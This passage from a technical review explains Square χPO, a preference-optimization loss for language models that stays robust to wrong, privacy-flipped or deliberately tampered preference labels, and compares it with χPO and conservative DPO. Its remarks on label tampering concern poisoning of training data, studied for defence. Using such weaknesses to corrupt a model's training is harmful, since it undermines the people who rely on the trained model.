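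Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, combine both kinds of protection. They keep χPO's link function and clipping but replace the log loss with a squared error,

[2P − 1 − cz]²,

where P is the model's implied preference for y₁ over y₂, and z is 1 if y₁ won and −1 if it lost. Without privacy protection, c = 1. A wrong label then has less influence. If the model is 87% sure of one response and the label favours the other, the push on the difference inside σ is 0.87 under the log loss and 0.20 under the squared error (P − label)². Zhou and colleagues stress that the log loss can grow without limit, though χPO's clipping already caps it at 2.13 when the maximum reward is 1.

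The factor c corrects for deliberate noise. To protect raters' privacy, a developer can flip each label at random, for example with a probability of 27%. This shrinks the average of z to 46% of its true value, and setting c = 2.16 restores it. If someone tampers with labels after the random flips rather than before, the correction also magnifies the effect of the tampering, and Zhou and colleagues find that the guarantee is worse.

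Square χPO retains a guarantee that depends on the coverage of a single policy, even when some labels come from an arbitrary source. But like χPO, it assumes that the reference model wrote both responses in every pair. Even if it handles the labels correctly, it would not be protected when other models wrote the dataset and responses that the reference model often gives are rare in it. Protection against bad labels also seems to add little in ordinary use. In Rashidinejad and Tian's experiments, conservative DPO, which treats each label as wrong with a fixed small probability, stayed within 1.5 points of DPO's length-controlled win rate in all four settings.
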